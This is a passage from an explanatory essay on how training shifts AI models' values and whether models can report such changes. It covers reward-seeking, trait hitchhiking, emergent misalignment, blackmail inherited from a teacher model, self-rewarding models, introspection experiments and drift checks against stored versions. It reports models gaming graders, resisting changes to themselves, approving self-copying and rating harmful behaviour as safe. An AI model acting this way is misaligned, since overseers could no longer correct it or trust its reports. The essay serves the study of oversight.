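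The result may not hold for other models either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this type of training, and found no effect. However, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training, and that suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward. Reinforcement learning can apparently produce reward-seeking but does not always do so.

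Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes current models as trying to appear successful. It attributes most of this behavior to a jumble of motives that happened to score well in training rather than to one coherent goal. If so, there may be no single aim for an overseer to find and remove.

### Why unrewarded traits spread

A grader can also strengthen traits it never scores. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes the same effect in AI training. For a trait that can be read off an answer, such as flattery, it is

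Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Here *T* is the average level of the trait across a model's answers, and *s* is how much of it a given answer has. The factor by which a round of training multiplies that answer's probability is *ω*. The covariance is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability, and negative when they tend to lose it. (The full equation has a second term, for traits measured inside the model, where the same answer can score differently after training.)

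Suppose a grader rewards only correctness, and one round of training makes correct answers 20% more likely and wrong ones 20% less likely.

| Kind of answer | Share before | *ω* | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Correct and plain | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Wrong and flattering | 20% | 0.8 | 16% |
| Wrong and plain | 30% | 0.8 | 24% |

Flattery rises from 50% to 52% of answers, although it did not affect the grades. The covariance gives the same increase. The average of *ω* × *s* is 0.52, and subtracting the product of their averages, 1 × 0.50, leaves 0.02. If flattery had been equally common among correct and wrong answers, its share would not have changed. In this example, the share can rise only to 60%, the share among correct answers at the start, and it gets there once every answer is correct.

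Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small language model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the grader rewarded correct answers whether or not they matched the hint. After 100 rounds of training with hints that were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect. The equation's estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes.

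That close match is less informative than it seems, because the equation follows from the definitions. The experiment mainly shows that researchers can estimate the equation's terms from a sample of answers. The equation also can't forecast a whole training run, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, because the covariance changes as the model changes.

A guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic gets more answers right by following a hint that is right half the time. This makes the habit of following hints more like the delivery robot's pursuit of full batteries, which continued after it stopped being useful, than like the foxes' ears, which played no part in why the foxes were chosen for breeding. Following hints is a habit rather than a value, but a value could presumably form the same way.

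Reward-seeking may spread for a similar reason, because guessing what a grader wants works on many tasks. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If 10,000 rewarded attempts all come from one task, a trick specific to that task can receive all 10,000 rewards. If they come from 100 tasks, each task-specific trick receives about 100, while a strategy that works on every task can still receive 10,000. In the post's toy model, reward-seeking could start very rare and still take over if training was varied enough.

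Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, restates such arguments in terms of measurable quantities. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favors strategies that work across many tasks. This is awkward for developers, who usually vary training to stop a model from learning narrow tricks.

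### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior could make it behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

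In a control experiment, the user in the examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class, and the model learned to write the same code but did not turn hostile. This suggests that the hostility depends on what the examples imply about the assistant that wrote them. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) consider the hypothesis that training pushes a model towards the sort of character who would give the answers it is trained on.

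Anthropic researchers later found that reinforcement learning had a similar effect on models that learned to cheat on coding tests. Developers can reduce this effect by telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy because it can still lead to unwanted behavior elsewhere.

Good behavior can also spread beyond the situations a model was trained on. While training a model, OpenAI included a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, using realistic situations from health, law and other fields. The model improved on a range of other tests of its conduct. Retraining a model may therefore bring unintended benefits as well as the risk of unintended changes.

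Predicting which will happen is hard. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a project in which a group trained models to have more or less of each of 24 tendencies and measured the effect on all 24, giving 1,152 combinations. The group then invited people to predict the results. A score of 0 meant no better than chance, and measurement noise limited the best possible score to 0.85. If blank predictions count as "no effect", the best entry, which was based on human psychology, scored 0.30, and several others were within the margin of error of it. The analogy with people therefore helps a little, but a developer could not rely on it to foresee side effects.

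Researchers can sometimes find the cause of unwanted behavior after it appears. Ai2 reports that Goodfire, an AI research company, traced unwanted behavior in one of Ai2's models to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. Goodfire could do this because Ai2, unlike most leading developers, publishes its training data and methods.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that text about AI in the first stage of a model's training affects how well the model behaves, and that later training weakens this effect but does not remove it. A model's starting values therefore come partly from text that nobody wrote to instill them.

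### Traits that pass from one model to the next

Developers often train a new model on answers written by an older one, called the teacher. Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind studied three traits that a version of Gemini had and other models lacked: expressing negative emotion, getting confused about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. They traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher.

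Removing bad examples did not solve the problem. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher model write the answers got rid of the confusion and the blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the remaining data carry the traits. One possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated data, provided the teacher and the student started from the same weights.

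Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* says that a teacher model's intentions can pass to a student model even when researchers have removed every example of the teacher acting on them. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, notes that an inherited trait may stay hidden until something triggers it, or may appear in one student and not another.

These findings support Hanson's guess that AI systems will pass their traits, including their faults, to their successors. Engels and Nanda point out that this can also help developers, who can pass on a good trait more easily once they have trained it into a teacher model.

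### A model that sets its own rewards

In all the experiments above, people or graders decided what to reward. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, rewarded its own answers. It answered 2,400 questions, mostly about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas, and gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9 with no set criteria. Training reinforced the answers it had rewarded highly.

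Zhong ran this 60 times, with the same questions in the same order, and got 60 somewhat different results. One model began answering as a Party loyalist, another wrote that it loved the universe, and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. One began adding to its answers that they deserved full marks. The original model always denied having feelings. Many of the trained models claimed to have them, though some of these had started answering yes to every question.

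Because the runs began identically, chance must have determined where each one ended up. Small differences in early answers changed what the model rewarded, which changed both its later answers and the judge that scored them. One would expect this of an agent that checks its values only against its own current judgment. But the model was small, Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project, and half of the runs explicitly invited the model to shape itself, while none asked it to stay the same. Some larger models have acted to keep their values during training without being told to, so an experiment in which such a model set its own rewards could turn out quite differently.

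## Experiments on whether AI systems can report their own changes

Researchers found these shifts by comparing models before and after training, or with and without pressure. To guard its own values, a model would itself need to be able to describe its present dispositions, know that they differ from its earlier ones, and judge the difference to be bad. An AI tutor might correctly report that it praises nearly every essay, yet not know that it used to be more critical. It might also know this and consider the change an improvement. Most experiments so far test only whether a model can describe itself as it is now.

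### Describing habits that training never named

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a habit, such as making risky economic decisions or writing insecure code, but didn't describe it. When the researchers then asked the models about themselves, without examples in the prompt, the models could often describe the habit. For example, a model trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure.

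The models did less well at reporting habits that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They could sometimes report that they had such a habit, even when the trigger was absent, but by default they could not state the trigger.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) gives a likely reason for both results. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave a simple trace in a model's activations, which works like a constant push in one direction. The push that changes the model's behavior can also change its self-description. The effect is weaker when the trained behavior depends on a trigger. Slow drift from months of varied training might not leave such a simple trace, in which case self-description would be harder than these experiments suggest.

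### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Emergent misalignment allows a harder test, because the model has to describe a broad change in its behavior that nobody trained it to make. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to repair each model by training it on correct answers or secure code.

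At each stage they measured how harmful the model's answers were, whether it said it would prefer harmful options, and how harmful it rated itself. They asked for the self-rating in four ways. In one, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. The table gives averages across the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harmfulness scores count only the worst of ten answers to each question, so changes within a column are more informative than differences between columns.

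| Model | Harmfulness of answers | Preference for harmful options | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then repaired | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then repaired | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The original models scored close to zero on all three measures. Self-ratings rose when the models became harmful and fell after the repair, so they are informative. But the repair cut the trivia models' self-rated harmfulness by 77% and the harmfulness of their answers by only 39%. The largest model recovered almost completely, and the gap came from the two smaller ones. An overseer who relied on the smaller models' self-ratings would have greatly overestimated how well the repair worked.

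The trivia models that called themselves harmful also overwhelmingly said they preferred the harmful options. They described their disposition accurately but did not report it as a fault to be fixed. Vaugrante and colleagues asked every version the same questions and compared the answers themselves, so the experiment did not test whether the models could detect that they had changed.

Other harmful models describe themselves as safe. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned an open model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on six kinds of bad examples. They showed each model descriptions of a clearly well-behaved AI system and a clearly harmful one, and asked which it resembled more. Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice chose the harmful system in 96% to 100% of trials. Models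 trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the well-behaved one every time. Yet over ten runs, the model trained on insecure code gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the test questions, the one trained on security advice to 97%, and the one trained on legal advice to 92%.

Seeing its own answers did not help the insecure-code model much. The researchers showed it an answer it had given beside an invented alternative, and asked which it would be more likely to produce. It picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was very harmful. Given a record of its past answers, such a model would probably dismiss the most harmful ones as unlike itself.

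The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. When Weckauff and colleagues used the same four rating methods, the three models that had identified with the well-behaved system scored between 0.28 and 0.41 for misalignment, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code averaged a similar 0.36. The ratings therefore detected a partial shift that a choice between two extreme descriptions missed. An overseer who asks only one kind of question could easily be misled.

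A model may rate itself accurately without inspecting itself. If fine-tuning pushes a model towards a malicious character, that character would naturally call itself malicious. A preliminary analysis of the Qwen models found that the activation patterns linked to harmful behavior were nearly independent of those linked to self-assessment. If that is right, training can change a model's behavior while leaving its self-description mostly unchanged.

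### Noticing an altered internal state

Researchers can test for self-inspection more directly by altering a model's activations and asking whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes experiments of this kind that Anthropic first published in 2025. The main one worked as follows:

1. The researchers asked a model to tell them about a word, such as "bread", and recorded its activations just before it replied.
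2. They subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represented bread.
3. They told the model that they might inject a thought into its network, and asked whether it detected one.
4. While it answered, they added the pattern to its activations.

A trial counted as a success only if the model identified the injected thought correctly and reported noticing it before mentioning the word for it. A model that mentioned the word first could have worked out the answer by reading its own reply.

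Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most favorable settings. When nothing was injected, Anthropic's publicly released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials. A report of an injected thought is therefore strong evidence of one, but a denial is only weak evidence against one. If half of all trials include an injection and every failure is a denial, a denial lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1)). In one failure, the injected word was "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

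The researchers also warned the model that something might happen, and a drifting system would not get such a warning. When they asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the injection. But VentureBeat quotes Lindsey as saying that the experiments put Claude "on hard mode", because nothing in its training had prepared it for the task.

Later work supports him on this by showing that the low detection rate in the original experiment is not a fixed limit. In *Latent Introspection*, a model's answers denied an injection that was clearly detectable in its internal signals. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained a small model on the task and raised its accuracy from 0.4% to 85% on concepts not included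 in its training, while false alarms fell from 6.7% to zero.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often detect an injection without being able to identify what had been injected. In such cases, the models tended to guess a common, concrete word such as "apple". A report that something has changed would still be useful to overseers, who could investigate the cause themselves, but they should not put much trust in the model's explanation.

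A lasting change of values is harder to detect than an injected word, for two reasons. First, the injection began partway through the text, so the model had processed the earlier part normally and may have had something to compare it with. After fine-tuning, every activation comes from the new weights, so the model has no normal activations for comparison. Second, training can also affect the model's ability to detect changes. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, this ability emerges in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training that changes the model's values could presumably damage it.

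Another experiment suggests how a changed model might accept its new conduct as its own. Lindsey's team inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When they also injected the pattern for bread into its activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. So it was checking the word against its earlier internal state, which many people in the choice blindness experiments failed to do. But this check fails if the same cause has changed both the conduct and the internal state behind it, as retraining does.

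### Predicting the effects of training

A model that could foresee a bad change might warn its developer beforehand. In the closest experiments to this, researchers train models to predict their own behavior. In *Looking Inward* (2024), trained models predicted what they would do in hypothetical situations better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers then changed a model's behavior, its predictions changed to match. This is good evidence that the model was drawing on something about itself, but the updated predictions don't indicate how it behaved before the change.

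Training a model to predict its own behavior can also change that behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that fine-tuning models to predict their own tendency to agree made their predictions much more accurate but also shifted the tendency. A model scored against its old behavior can therefore seem to know itself better than it does, so it is fairer to measure the behavior again after training.

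Training a model on descriptions of itself can change more than how it describes itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on statements about what the models were. Even when the statements included no goals or preferences, some models became more likely to reject changes to themselves and to approve of copying themselves. The models only chose between options in written scenarios, so they might not act this way in practice. Still, training a model to give fuller reports about itself could make it less willing to accept correction.

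None of these experiments asked a model to forecast how a planned round of training would change its values. Such forecasts are probably hard for anyone to make, since the best entry in the contest to predict how training one tendency would affect others explained only part of what happened.

### How a changed model can pass an honest self-review

Judging a change to be bad requires a standard, and the standard may have changed too. In simplified form:

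fault found by self-review = present standard − present conduct

drift = earlier standard − present standard

Suppose an AI tutor points out the main flaw in 90% of weak essays at release and considers that rate about right. Its developer then retrains it on students' ratings. The tutor now points out the flaw in 78% of weak essays and believes the other students need encouragement more. If the developer asks whether it gives students the criticism they need, it will honestly answer yes, because it judges its behavior by its current standard, which has also dropped by 12 percentage points. A better ability to inspect its own activations would not have changed its answer.

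The developer could give the tutor its original written instructions and ask it to judge itself against them. That would catch an obvious violation, but instructions use words like "constructive" and "appropriate", which the tutor would interpret according to its present values.

AI companies already use models to review their own safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Claude may well find errors the staff missed. But it is a weak check on any fault it shares with the models being assessed, because it would tend to consider the results of that fault reasonable.

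### Asking a stored version the same questions

A developer can instead give the same questions to the current model and a stored earlier version. Vaugrante and colleagues' experiment comes close to this check. Every version answered the same questions, and an unaltered GPT-4.1 scored how harmful the answers were. The largest fine-tuned models had started from GPT-4.1, so their own earlier version graded them, using standards that fine-tuning had not changed.

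The tutor's developer could give the same 100 weak essays to the stored version and the current one, and have a separate judge record whether each reply points out the main flaw.

| | Present version points it out | Present version does not |
|---|---|---|
| Stored version points it out | 74 | 16 |
| Stored version does not | 4 | 6 |

The total has fallen from 90 to 78, but the two versions differ on 20 essays, and the present version is more lenient on 16 of them. If the versions had the same tendencies, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the tutor has changed, without asking the tutor about itself.

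However, the comparison would miss any habit whose trigger is not in the 100 essays. For example, if the tutor has become harsher towards students who write in a second language, and none of the essays is by such a student, the table will look the same. The tutor could also give the same replies as before for a new reason, such as keeping students on the platform. This would show only on essays where the new aim conflicts with the old one.

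Testing a model only once can also miss rare behavior. All of Weckauff and colleagues' fine-tuned models looked more harmful over ten runs than over one. If a model gives a harmful reply to some question 10% of the time, a single run will usually miss it, while ten runs have a 65% chance of catching it (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Repeating a question is easy with an AI system, which does not remember its last answers, so developers have little reason to ask only once.

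The stored version also has to be old enough to show gradual change, because a developer who compares each release only with the previous one could approve a series of small declines, as NASA did with its seals.

People or separate AI systems run these comparisons. A changed model might be a poor judge of the answers. Weckauff and colleagues' fine-tuned models underrated the harm in other models' harmful answers and overrated it in harmless ones, though this may only be because they tend to give middling scores.

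### How far outside evaluators trust current methods

In its August report, Anthropic concludes that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all its behavior without the company knowing. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests of current ones. It also acknowledges that some forms of misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than it expects. A fixed set of questions can miss such misalignment too.

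METR, the nonprofit evaluator, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They had less faith in the safeguards or in the training meant to give the models good values. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

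The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the closer access the company has since given METR's embedded evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but Jurkovic and colleagues write that the company removed nothing and that their conclusions stayed the same. Their reassurance is temporary, because a model's lack of capability protects people only until a more capable model replaces it.
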